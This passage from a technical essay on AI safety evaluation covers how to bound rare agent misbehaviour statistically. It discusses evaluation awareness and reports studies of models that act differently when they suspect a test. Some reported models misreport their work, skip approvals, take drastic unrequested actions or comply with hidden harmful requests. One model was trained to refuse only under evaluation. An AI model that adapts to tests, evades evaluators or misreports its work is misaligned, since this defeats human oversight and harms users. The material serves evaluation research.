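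Direct evidence on how behaviour changes with realism is mixed. Ivanov says that when he made a highly realistic alignment benchmark less realistic, the models' behaviour didn't change, although a similar experiment in another paper did find an effect. His comment gives no figures, and a finding of no change is informative only if the test was large enough to detect a change that mattered.

### How many runs a comparison needs

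Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The number of independent runs needed at each level is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated with the unrounded values, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences need very large samples.

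| Rate at one level | Rate at the other | Runs needed at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

The ratio is 2 in every row, but detecting it takes about ten times as many runs each time the rates fall tenfold. This is another reason to use honeypots. A behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 ordinary sessions may occur in 10% of honeypots, where a few hundred runs can reveal a doubling.

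Lim and Neo ran 100 audits for each model and scenario, which is enough to show large differences but not small ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's credentials in 6 audits, and the model with the lowest rate did so in 1. Assuming the runs are independent, two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time.

A threshold can be even harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of opportunities while it suspects a test and in 20% once it is confident that the situation is real. If the most realistic scenarios convince it only 1% of the time, its overall misbehaviour rate in those scenarios rises only to 1.19%. Detecting that rise would take about 47,000 runs at each level of realism, even though the rate in deployment might be twenty times the rate in less realistic tests.

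Repeating a few scenarios many times gives less information than spreading the same number of runs over many different scenarios. Suppose the developer gets 2,300 runs at a level by running 46 scenarios 50 times each. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,300 runs give about as much information as 390 independent runs. In the realism check by Lim and Neo, 92% of the variation in the audits' scores was between sessions, so more audits of the same sessions would have added little information about realism in other sessions.

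Running the same tasks at both levels can reduce the number of tasks needed. To distinguish a 1% misbehaviour rate from a 2% rate, the developer might need only about 800 tasks if every task that produces misbehaviour at the less realistic level also produces it at the more realistic one. The reduction will usually be smaller because a model's responses vary from run to run.

### When more realism changes the request

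Even a large comparison can mislead if the model's task also changes in the more realistic scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into this problem with critique refinement, their method of revising each of the auditor's messages to look more like real use. Besides realism, they measured how "concerning" the model's behaviour was. Two judge models rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–1. With refinement, the average rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. On a subset of about 50 audit instructions, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

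Critique refinement also made the audits longer and more gradual for every model, and made the harmful requests less obvious. The results therefore don't by themselves show that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour in tests, or that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it thinks a situation is real.

In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from unrequested drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to take them when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stop and could not reach anyone who might help. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. It had also complied with blunt harmful requests more than the other models, and critique refinement removed many of those requests. Its lower score in the realistic audits could therefore come from the new situations alone,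 even if its beliefs about being tested did not change.

Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when a request in a standard audit was openly harmful. In the realistic audits, it often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals in the realistic audits and claimed to have done things it hadn't. Those audits were longer, which gave it more chances to misreport its work, and the approval steps came from their more realistic standing instructions. These are real faults that a developer would want to know about, but the rise in scores doesn't show how much each model's behaviour changes when the same request looks more real.

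GPT-5.5's fall remained when the researchers looked only at audits that had stayed on their original instruction, but those audits could still differ in more than realism. An instruction to test whether a model will help conceal fraud, for example, can lead to a direct order in one audit and a series of innocent-looking accounting tasks in another. To isolate realism, the developer has to keep the wording of the request, the model's permissions and the length of the task the same, and change only the surroundings.

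The scores didn't rise steadily with realism either. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers increased the number of revisions step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6's scores for concerning behaviour rose at first and then levelled off, while realism kept improving over much of the range. Opus 4.7's score rose slightly and then returned to its starting level. A trend fitted to the first few steps would have overestimated later bad behaviour for all three models.

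Other studies have found less misbehaviour in more realistic tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe Gram, an auditing tool for agents based on Google's Gemini models. Its developers found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Because the nudges changed along with the environment, the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* compares each model's responses to original prompts and to versions rewritten to look more like real use. With the rewritten prompts, deceptive responses fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13%, so the models looked worse when the prompts resembled a test. A developer therefore can't assume that unrealistic tests always make a model look safer than it is.

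### Changing only what the model believes

If the request has to stay the same, the developer can try to change only the model's belief about whether it is in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the resulting difference in behaviour the *evaluation differential*, which they define as the difference between test-like and deployment-like contexts, averaged over a set of tasks. Each task appears in both contexts, so a difference in the mix of tasks can't affect the result.

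The simplest way to measure how realism affects misbehaviour is to remove signs of a test one at a time. A developer might first replace a file name such as "solution.py", then rewrite an exam-style question as an ordinary request, and run the task again after each change. A sign matters if removing it changes the misbehaviour rate enough to affect the safety claim. This method can miss signs that matter, because if either the file name or the question is enough to make the model suspicious, removing only one will have no effect.

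Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning by inserting or removing a thought about being in a test, then letting the model continue from there. Schoen and colleagues did this in experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025, and covert misbehaviour rose when they removed such thoughts. They had trained the models not to scheme, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of its apparent benefit may have come from the models recognising tests better. Removing these thoughts doesn't recreate deployment, because the scenario is still artificial in other ways.

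The effect can depend on what kind of test the model identifies in its reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the open model Qwen3-32B's responses to risky requests. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. The researchers then inserted different thoughts into responses that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 thoughts moved compliance in the predicted direction, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

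The two effects could therefore cancel, so a developer who removes all mentions of tests could see little overall change. This might help explain why results differ between studies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found effects that varied in size and direction between models.

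Editing a model's reasoning also doesn't remove its unstated recognition that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI figures in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, but identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards. Removing its stated suspicions would change few transcripts, even if it had recognised many more of the tests.

The developer could instead tell the model directly that it is in a test or in real use, but the statement may not change what the model believes. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § whenever it recognised a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of responses without a statement and in 94.3% when the standing instructions said that the model was being evaluated. In a set of scenarios where an agent could turn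 against its own organisation, the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. If misbehaviour had not changed there, the most likely explanation would be that the statement had failed to change the model's belief. Experiments that try to change a model's belief therefore need to check in every scenario whether the belief changed, and simple statements may work least well in agent scenarios.

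*Activation steering* changes the model's internal state instead of the text it reads. The researcher records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Subtracting the average for the evaluator prompts from the average for the real-user prompts gives a direction. Adding this direction to the activations during a task should make the model act more as if it were in deployment.

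Hua and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are harmless labels for the kinds of data that code uses, during tests but not in deployment. They therefore knew that steering it towards deployment should reduce the type hints, and it did. This is good evidence that steering can remove one trained reaction to tests, but weaker evidence about a model that has learned to recognise tests in its own way, especially if the difference in its behaviour is harder to see than type hints.

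Steering can also damage a model's general performance. Donnelly and colleagues tried different strengths and layers, and chose the most effective combination that kept performance intact. It changed the activations in six layers, each by 10% or 12% of their normal size. Steering too strongly may make the model misbehave more because it is confused, or less because it can no longer carry out a complicated plan. To separate these effects from a change in belief, a developer can repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength and check the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

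It is also hard to confirm that steering has removed the model's suspicion. Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol as a record of when their model had recognised a test, and tried to predict the symbol's appearance from the model's activations. None of the methods did so reliably, including ten linear probes of a kind often used to find steering directions. A probe could therefore show that the model no longer suspects a test when it still does. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced awareness in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but leaves open whether it would work in the largest models, where awareness may be spread more widely through the activations.

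If steering works, it measures only the part of the gap that comes from the agent recognising that it is being tested. Suppose steering raises an agent's misbehaviour from 1% to 3% of honeypots without changing its ordinary performance. Recognition then accounts for about a factor of three in those scenarios. Steering would not reveal the effect of other differences between tests and real use, such as a missing sandbox.

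## Calculating an upper bound from the samples

Suppose a developer replays 300,000 turns with the coding agent, and the grader finds no unapproved deletions. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent makes such a deletion in a share *q* of turns, and the turns are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* turns is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* that brings this probability down to 5%:

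(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

If the grader finds no deletions in *n* turns, the 95% upper limit on the deletion rate is 3/*n*, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, rounded up slightly. For 300,000 turns, that limit is 1 per 100,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the grader finds one deletion, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if it finds two, to 6.3/*n*.

Engineers already use this rule for software that must almost never fail. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) discusses the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. At the Sizewell B power station in England, testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the software fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a failure.

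The safety standard IEC 61508 sets conditions for using the rule. The tests must have the same mix of situations as real use, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. A replay with an AI agent can break all three, and breaking any one of them makes 3/*n* too low.

If a reactor's software fails a test, the engineers correct it and restart the count from zero. An AI developer who retrains a model after finding a deletion should also start again, with new prefixes, because the retrained model may have learned to behave well only in situations like the one where the developer found the deletion.

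### Missed cases and related turns

If the grader catches only a share *s* of deletions, the rule limits the rate of deletions it would catch, which is *s* times the true rate. The limit on the true rate is therefore

3/(*sn*)

With *s* at 0.6, the limit for 300,000 clean turns rises from 1 to about 1.7 per 100,000. The developer has to estimate *s*, usually by giving the grader cases that people have already labelled. If the grader catches 60 of 100 known deletions, the true share it catches could be as low as 51% at 95% confidence, which raises the limit to about 2 per 100,000. The labelled cases also have to resemble the ones the grader would face in the replay. A grader that catches nearly every obvious deletion may miss many subtle ones, and a new model may fail in subtler ways than the old one.

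Related turns carry less information than independent ones. If each conversation supplies *m* turns and the outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of turns is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 300,000 turns come from 30,000 conversations of ten turns each, with a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same conversation. They carry as much information as about 107,000 independent turns, so the limit for a perfect grader is 2.8 per 100,000 instead of 1. But when no turn contains a deletion, the developer can't estimate the correlation from the sample. The cautious choice is to count each conversation once, which gives a limit of 3/30,000, or 10 per 100,000 turns, however strongly the turns within a conversation are related.

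A replay that takes only one turn from each conversation mostly avoids this problem, though conversations can still be related if they come from the same user or codebase. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a related method in which the assessor states a few prior beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Of the starting assumptions that fit those beliefs, the method uses the ones that give the least confidence in the final bound. This guards against overconfidence, but the result still depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, which may be hard to justify for a new kind of model.

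### Failures that a large sample would miss

OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears in a million samples is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. The developer would need about 30 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about once a day.

A grader for file deletion can flag a single case, but an audit for new kinds of misbehaviour may reveal a pattern only after several. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated how common an undiscovered kind of misbehaviour could be in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least 10 times. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any that was common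 enough to matter.

Dividing the 5% risk among 10 kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The researchers therefore needed the rate θ at which a kind of misbehaviour has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] = 0.005

This happens when the expected number of appearances is about 20, so θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. Because the audit found no new kinds, the researchers can be 95% confident, if the assumptions hold, that no new kind was that common. At 10 million turns a day, a kind just below the threshold would still produce almost 290 incidents a day.

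The threshold depends much more on the quality of the audit than on the assumed number of new kinds. Allowing for 100 kinds instead of 10 would raise it only to about 3.4 per 100,000, but if the audit needed 50 appearances to notice a pattern, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000. If the audit could never recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, no sample would be large enough. The researchers assumed that the audit never misses a kind that appears more than 10 times, but their evidence for this is limited to calculator hacking.

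Williams and colleagues ran this audit after release. A developer who replayed 200,000 prefixes before release and made the same assumptions would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000, which would apply only to the replay.

### From the test sample to deployment

To extend an upper bound on the misbehavior rate in tests to real use, the developer has to account for differences in the mix of contexts. As before, let *P*(*x*) be the share of tests with context *x*, *Q*(*x*) its share of deployment, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the model misbehaves in it. A deployment context is *covered* if it could have appeared in the test sample. The *transfer factor*, *K*, is the largest ratio of *Q*(*x*) to *P*(*x*) among covered contexts, so *Q*(*x*) ≤ *K* × *P*(*x*) for all of them. The *uncovered share*, β, is the share of deployment made up of contexts that are not covered.

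The deployment rate is the sum of *Q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all contexts. Over the covered contexts, the sum is at most *K* times the sum of *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*), and so at most *K* times the test rate. In the uncovered contexts, the model could misbehave every time, so they add at most β. Together,

deployment rate ≤ *K* × test rate + β

For rare behaviour, this limit can be far tighter than one based on total variation distance, because *K* multiplies a small test rate. In the earlier example, where clean-up tasks made up 2% of tests and 10% of real use, *K* is 5 and β is zero. The test rate was about 3 per 100,000, so the rate in real use is at most about 15 per 100,000. Using total variation distance alone, we could only limit the gap between the two rates to 8,000 per 100,000.

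Bishop and Povyakalo derived the same scaling by *K* for reactor software. In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes of emergency and support a limit of about 1 failure in 1,000. One class received only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%. If it actually makes up 10.2% of emergencies, it is 51 times as common as in the tests, and the limit rises to about 51 in 1,000, or 40 in 1,000 by an exact calculation. Adding 300 tests of that class lowers the worst case to about 2.2 in 1,000. It stays above 1 in 1,000 because another lightly tested class could also be more common than expected. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original limit holds even if any class is ten percentage points more common than planned.

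The method treats a class with no tests as though the system always fails in it, which is why β appears in the inequality. A developer can reduce *K* by adding tests of rare situations, but reducing β requires a way to test situations that the sample couldn't include.

The inequality holds only if the model behaves the same way in test and real contexts that it can't tell apart. Suppose a test and a real task both ask the agent to free up disk space, but the test folder has an obviously invented name. The developer may count these as the same kind of task, but the agent can tell them apart and may behave differently. The real task then belongs in the uncovered share. If the agent could recognise every test in a suite, β would be 1 and the inequality would give no useful limit.

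Like the limit based on total variation distance, the inequality fails if the test software changes the model's response. No choice of *K* based on users' requests can account for that error.

### The file-deletion example

Suppose the agent makes no unapproved deletions in 300,000 independent test turns. The grader catches 60% of deletions, no covered kind of task is more than 5 times as common in deployment as in the tests, and 1 in 10,000 real turns has a context that the tests could not have contained. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real product. The calculation is

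5 × 3/(0.6 × 300,000) + 1/10,000 ≈ 1.8/10,000

With 95% confidence, and if the assumed values of *s*, *K* and β are right, the agent makes at most about 1,800 unapproved deletions a day at 10 million turns a day, and possibly none. The absolute gap between deployment and tests can't be larger than the deployment rate, so the agent makes at most about 18 more unapproved deletions per 100,000 turns in deployment than in tests.

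The uncovered share contributes 1,000 of the 1,800 deletions. More testing reduces only the other 800:

| Clean test turns | Covered contexts, deletions a day | Uncovered contexts, deletions a day | Upper limit, deletions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 833 | 1,000 | 1,833 |
| 3 million | 83 | 1,000 | 1,083 |
| 30 million | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Running ten times as many tests lowers the limit by about 40%, but the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 7%. If the developer instead keeps the original 300,000 turns and covers nine-tenths of the missing contexts, the limit falls to about 930 a day, which is lower than unlimited testing of the originally covered contexts could achieve.

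The balance would be different if the turns were closely related. If they came from 30,000 conversations and the developer counted each conversation once, the covered contexts would contribute about 8,300 deletions a day to the bound. Sampling more conversations would then lower the bound a great deal, until β again contributed more than the covered contexts.

### Oversampling risky contexts

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could measure rarer failures through *stratified sampling*. The developer divides the traffic into groups, tests more traffic from the groups where misbehaviour is more likely, and corrects for the skewed sample. If *w* is a group's share of deployment traffic and *r* is its misbehaviour rate in the tests, the overall estimate is the sum of *w* × *r* over the groups.

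In the clean-up example, deletions occur in 100 of every 100,000 clean-up tasks and 1 of every 100,000 other tasks. An ordinary sample of 100,000 real tasks would contain about 10 deletions from clean-up tasks. If half the sample were clean-up tasks, it would contain about 50. After reweighting, the estimate would be as precise as one from an ordinary sample about three times as large.

A developer can also reweight existing tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this for cases when a suite's mix of tests doesn't match expected use. Each class of test gets a weight based on its modelled share of real use and its share of the suite. The result is only as good as the model of real use, and reweighting can't make up for a class that has no tests.

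Oversampling a risky group can raise the upper limit when the tests produce no incidents. With enough tests of each group, the limit is then about 3 times the largest ratio of a group's *w* to its number of tests. Suppose a risky group makes up 2% of deployment and receives half of 300,000 tests. The remaining 98% of deployment gets the other 150,000 tests, and because the clean result in the risky group doesn't rule out failures elsewhere, the overall limit is about 2 per 100,000, twice as high as for an ordinary sample of 300,000.

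Oversampling lowers the limit only if the developer has separate grounds for believing that the rest of the traffic is safer. For example, an agent with read-only access can't delete files. If only 2% of turns give the agent permission to delete files, the developer can run all 300,000 tests on those turns. The limit across all traffic is then 0.02 × 3/300,000, or 0.02 per 100,000, which is one-fiftieth of the limit from an ordinary sample of the same size. But if the developer has wrongly classed 1 in 100,000 turns as read-only, those turns are untested and add 1 per 100,000 to the limit, 50 times as much as the sampling error does.

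### Making rare responses more common

A developer can also make rare responses to a single prompt more frequent. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

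To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers used *importance sampling*. They built an unsafe version of each model by steering its activations away from refusal, and sampled responses from that version. They then weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated probability = average of [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes response *y*, *q*(*y*) is the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and *h*(*y*) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful response once in 100,000 tries and the unsafe version writes it once in 10. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of an incident. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the response appears about 100 times, which adds up to about 0.01 incidents. Dividing by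 the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

The weights become unstable if the two models differ too much, so the researchers could blend the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version, or let the original model finish a response that the unsafe version had started. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The ordinary estimates used 10,000 responses per request, and requests that produced no harmful responses were left out, so the comparison gives little evidence of accuracy for much rarer events.

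The method needs an accurate grader and access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Long agent runs would be harder because the weight is a product over all the tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time). If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000.

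Importance sampling can give a precise-looking estimate that is too low. Suppose an agent can delete a home folder through either of two mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The unsafe version makes the first mistake in 10% of runs but makes the second no more often than the original. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would almost certainly contain no example of the second mistake, so they would give a steady estimate of about 1 in a million, half the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. If the second mistake did appear, its weight would be so large that the estimate would jump far above the true rate.

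Yang and colleagues train the unsafe version's weights so that it produces more of the ways an event can happen. They penalise it for moving too far from the original and monitor how stable the importance weights are. Their method doesn't need examples of the event, but it does need a signal that can guide training towards it. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison.

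That is a large gain, but the estimates are still rough. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger of the two models in the study had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The method has not been tested on an agent that deletes files after hundreds of commands.

Other methods search for rare inputs instead of rare responses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen word the model's most likely next one. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), input searches of this kind often find no input that triggers the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero. That zero is not a reliable upper bound, because the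 search may have failed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer can also estimate the risk from a large number of queries by testing a small number thoroughly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it contains the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test response contains the behaviour, some queries will have higher probabilities than others. The paper uses the highest ones to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

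The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. As a result, −log *p* for the worst query should shrink by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. These are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent fell by a third when the number of queries grew tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

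Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, so it would have failed as an upper bound in about a third of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

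Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating responses. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses and searched them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

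The researchers note that a fit to ten queries is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The test set may also be too small to show how the model responds to the riskiest queries. If 1 query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that almost always makes the model comply, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include no such queries, and the line through the ten highest scores may not reflect the risk they pose.

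Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can have effects of this size. They had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the riskiest rewording. A developer who sorts queries by topic could therefore treat two requests as the same kind of context even though the model responds to them very differently. The transfer inequality would then fail unless the tests also matched the way real users phrase their requests.

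Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a new set. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to make the forecast, and found that it closely matched the results for the other 70%. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so the two sets probably contained many versions of the same requests. This overlap would make the forecast easier than one for new kinds of requests.

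Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which amounts to setting *K* to 1 and β to 0. They don't test what happens when users change their requests to suit a new model. Oversampling and importance sampling have the same limitation when they start from old prefixes. Williams and colleagues warn that, even after correction, a skewed sample would be insufficient if a new model's abilities create risks that those prefixes don't bring out. In the file-deletion example, these methods could at best remove the 800 deletions a day that covered contexts contribute. To promise no more than one deletion a day, the developer would need an uncovered share below 1 in 10 million, however many samples it had.

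## What must be assumed about situations no test has covered

Suppose a developer is comparing two coding agents. One never deletes files without approval. The other behaves identically in every situation the tests could contain, but deletes the user's files without approval in every other situation. Both agents have a clean record after 300,000 test turns, and both would still have one after 300 million. If the uncovered share β is 1 in 10,000, then over 10 million real turns a day the first agent makes no unapproved deletions and the second makes 1,000. The developer can't tell the agents apart from the test transcripts, so promising fewer than 1,000 unapproved deletions a day requires either other evidence or an assumption about the uncovered situations.

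### Two models with the same test record

Liu (2026), in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, generalises this example to an auditor who wants to certify that a model's risk in deployment is below some limit. The result assumes that the auditor sees only transcripts from situations the evaluation can produce, that deployment includes dangerous situations outside that set, and that a model's behaviour in those situations can vary independently of its behaviour in tests. An unsafe model can then behave exactly like a safe one in every situation the evaluation can produce and fail in the others. The auditor sees the same distribution of transcripts from both models, so any certification rule will pass the unsafe model as often as the safe one.

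Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can identify the goals or rules behind a model's behaviour. The theorem has three premises:

1. The tests cover a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The model can respond to some signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. Two different sets of goals would produce the same behaviour on every tested history and different behaviour elsewhere.

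Under these premises, no behavioural test can establish which goals the model has. The third premise contains most of the conclusion, so the practical question is whether real models satisfy it. The result doesn't require deception, because a fragile model that relies on some regular feature of the tests would look the same to the evaluator as one that deliberately adapts to them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in deployment they appear only half the time. A robust agent always avoids the lava, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

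A developer who knew that half of deployment would lack guardrails could have set β at 0.5. The inequality with *K* and β would then have given an upper limit of just over 50%, close to the conditional agent's actual failure rate. But the robust agent, which almost never fails, would have had the same limit. The inequality has to hold for the worst model that fits the evidence, so a model's good behavior in untested situations doesn't lower its limit.

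To show that a language model can behave conditionally, Santos-Grueiro trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print a "refuse" label when its standing instructions described an evaluation and a "comply" label when they described deployment. It printed the correct label for every new prompt as long as the instructions kept their original wording. With reworded instructions, it printed the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials, mostly because it stopped printing a valid label. It printed "comply" only once in the 1,440 trials with reworded deployment instructions.

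The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model with two modes of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence against assuming that training's bias toward simple solutions will rule out such models. But the training examples explicitly rewarded the two modes, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would arise without that reward.

### Situations that the tests rarely reach

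A situation can also be possible in tests but so rare that it never comes up. Liu shows that if an evaluation reaches the dangerous situations with probability ε per run, the number of runs needed to detect a problem grows in proportion to 1/ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, also calculates how wrong an estimate can be when the tests are too few. Let δ be the share of deployment that contains such a situation, *m* the number of tests, and *L* the difference the situation makes to the probability of failure. For tests drawn at random, the average error of any estimation method, in the worst case, is at least

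(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose a kind of shared folder appears in 1 of every 2 million test contexts but in 1 of every 1,000 real ones, and that the agent might always delete files there. With 300,000 tests, the worst-case average error is more than 21 per 100,000, which exceeds the gap of 20 per 100,000 that the developer hoped to promise. The developer would need about 6 million random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the folder at least once.

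A tester who chooses each test in light of earlier results may do much better. Srivastava's minimum error for such a tester depends on ε instead of δ, and is only about 0.01 per 100,000 in this example, so the theorem does not rule out finding the problem with a targeted search. Srivastava recovers a large gap by assuming that secret information, such as a cryptographic key, is available in deployment and that no practical search could find the trigger without it. This result is relevant to deliberately hidden triggers, but much less so to an agent that makes mistakes with an unfamiliar folder.

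Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a test by the largest factor by which its result can shift a reviewer's beliefs. For example, 300,000 turns without a file deletion are about 20 times as likely from an agent that never deletes files as from one that deletes them once in 100,000 turns. If the second agent deletes files only once in 10 million turns, the factor is only 1.03. If two agents behave identically in tests, the factor is exactly 1, however many tests the developer runs. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too weak for rare, catastrophic ones.

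### Assumptions that restore a limit

Liu uses the term *bridge assumptions* for whatever connects behaviour in tests to behaviour in deployment. A simple one is that the misbehaviour rate in uncovered situations is at most *u*. The inequality then becomes

deployment rate ≤ *K* × test rate + β × *u*

The earlier calculation used the worst case, a *u* of 100%. If the developer can justify a *u* of 1%, uncovered situations contribute at most 10 deletions a day instead of 1,000, and the total limit falls from about 1,800 to about 840. The developer can't justify that figure from the clean test record, because the unsafe agent has the same record and a *u* of 100%.

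Liu lists several kinds of bridge, including wider tests, structural restrictions and trusted evidence from outside the model's behaviour. Wider tests reduce β directly. They don't have to include every situation, because a situation counts as covered if it could have been in the sample. Suppose the developer lists 100 kinds of deployment and tests 30 drawn at random, and the model can't detect which. If the model misbehaves in 8 of the 100, badly enough that a test of any of them would reveal it, the chance of missing all 8 is about 5%. If it misbehaves in only one, the chance of missing it is 70%. The draw also can't include a kind of deployment that the developer didn't list.

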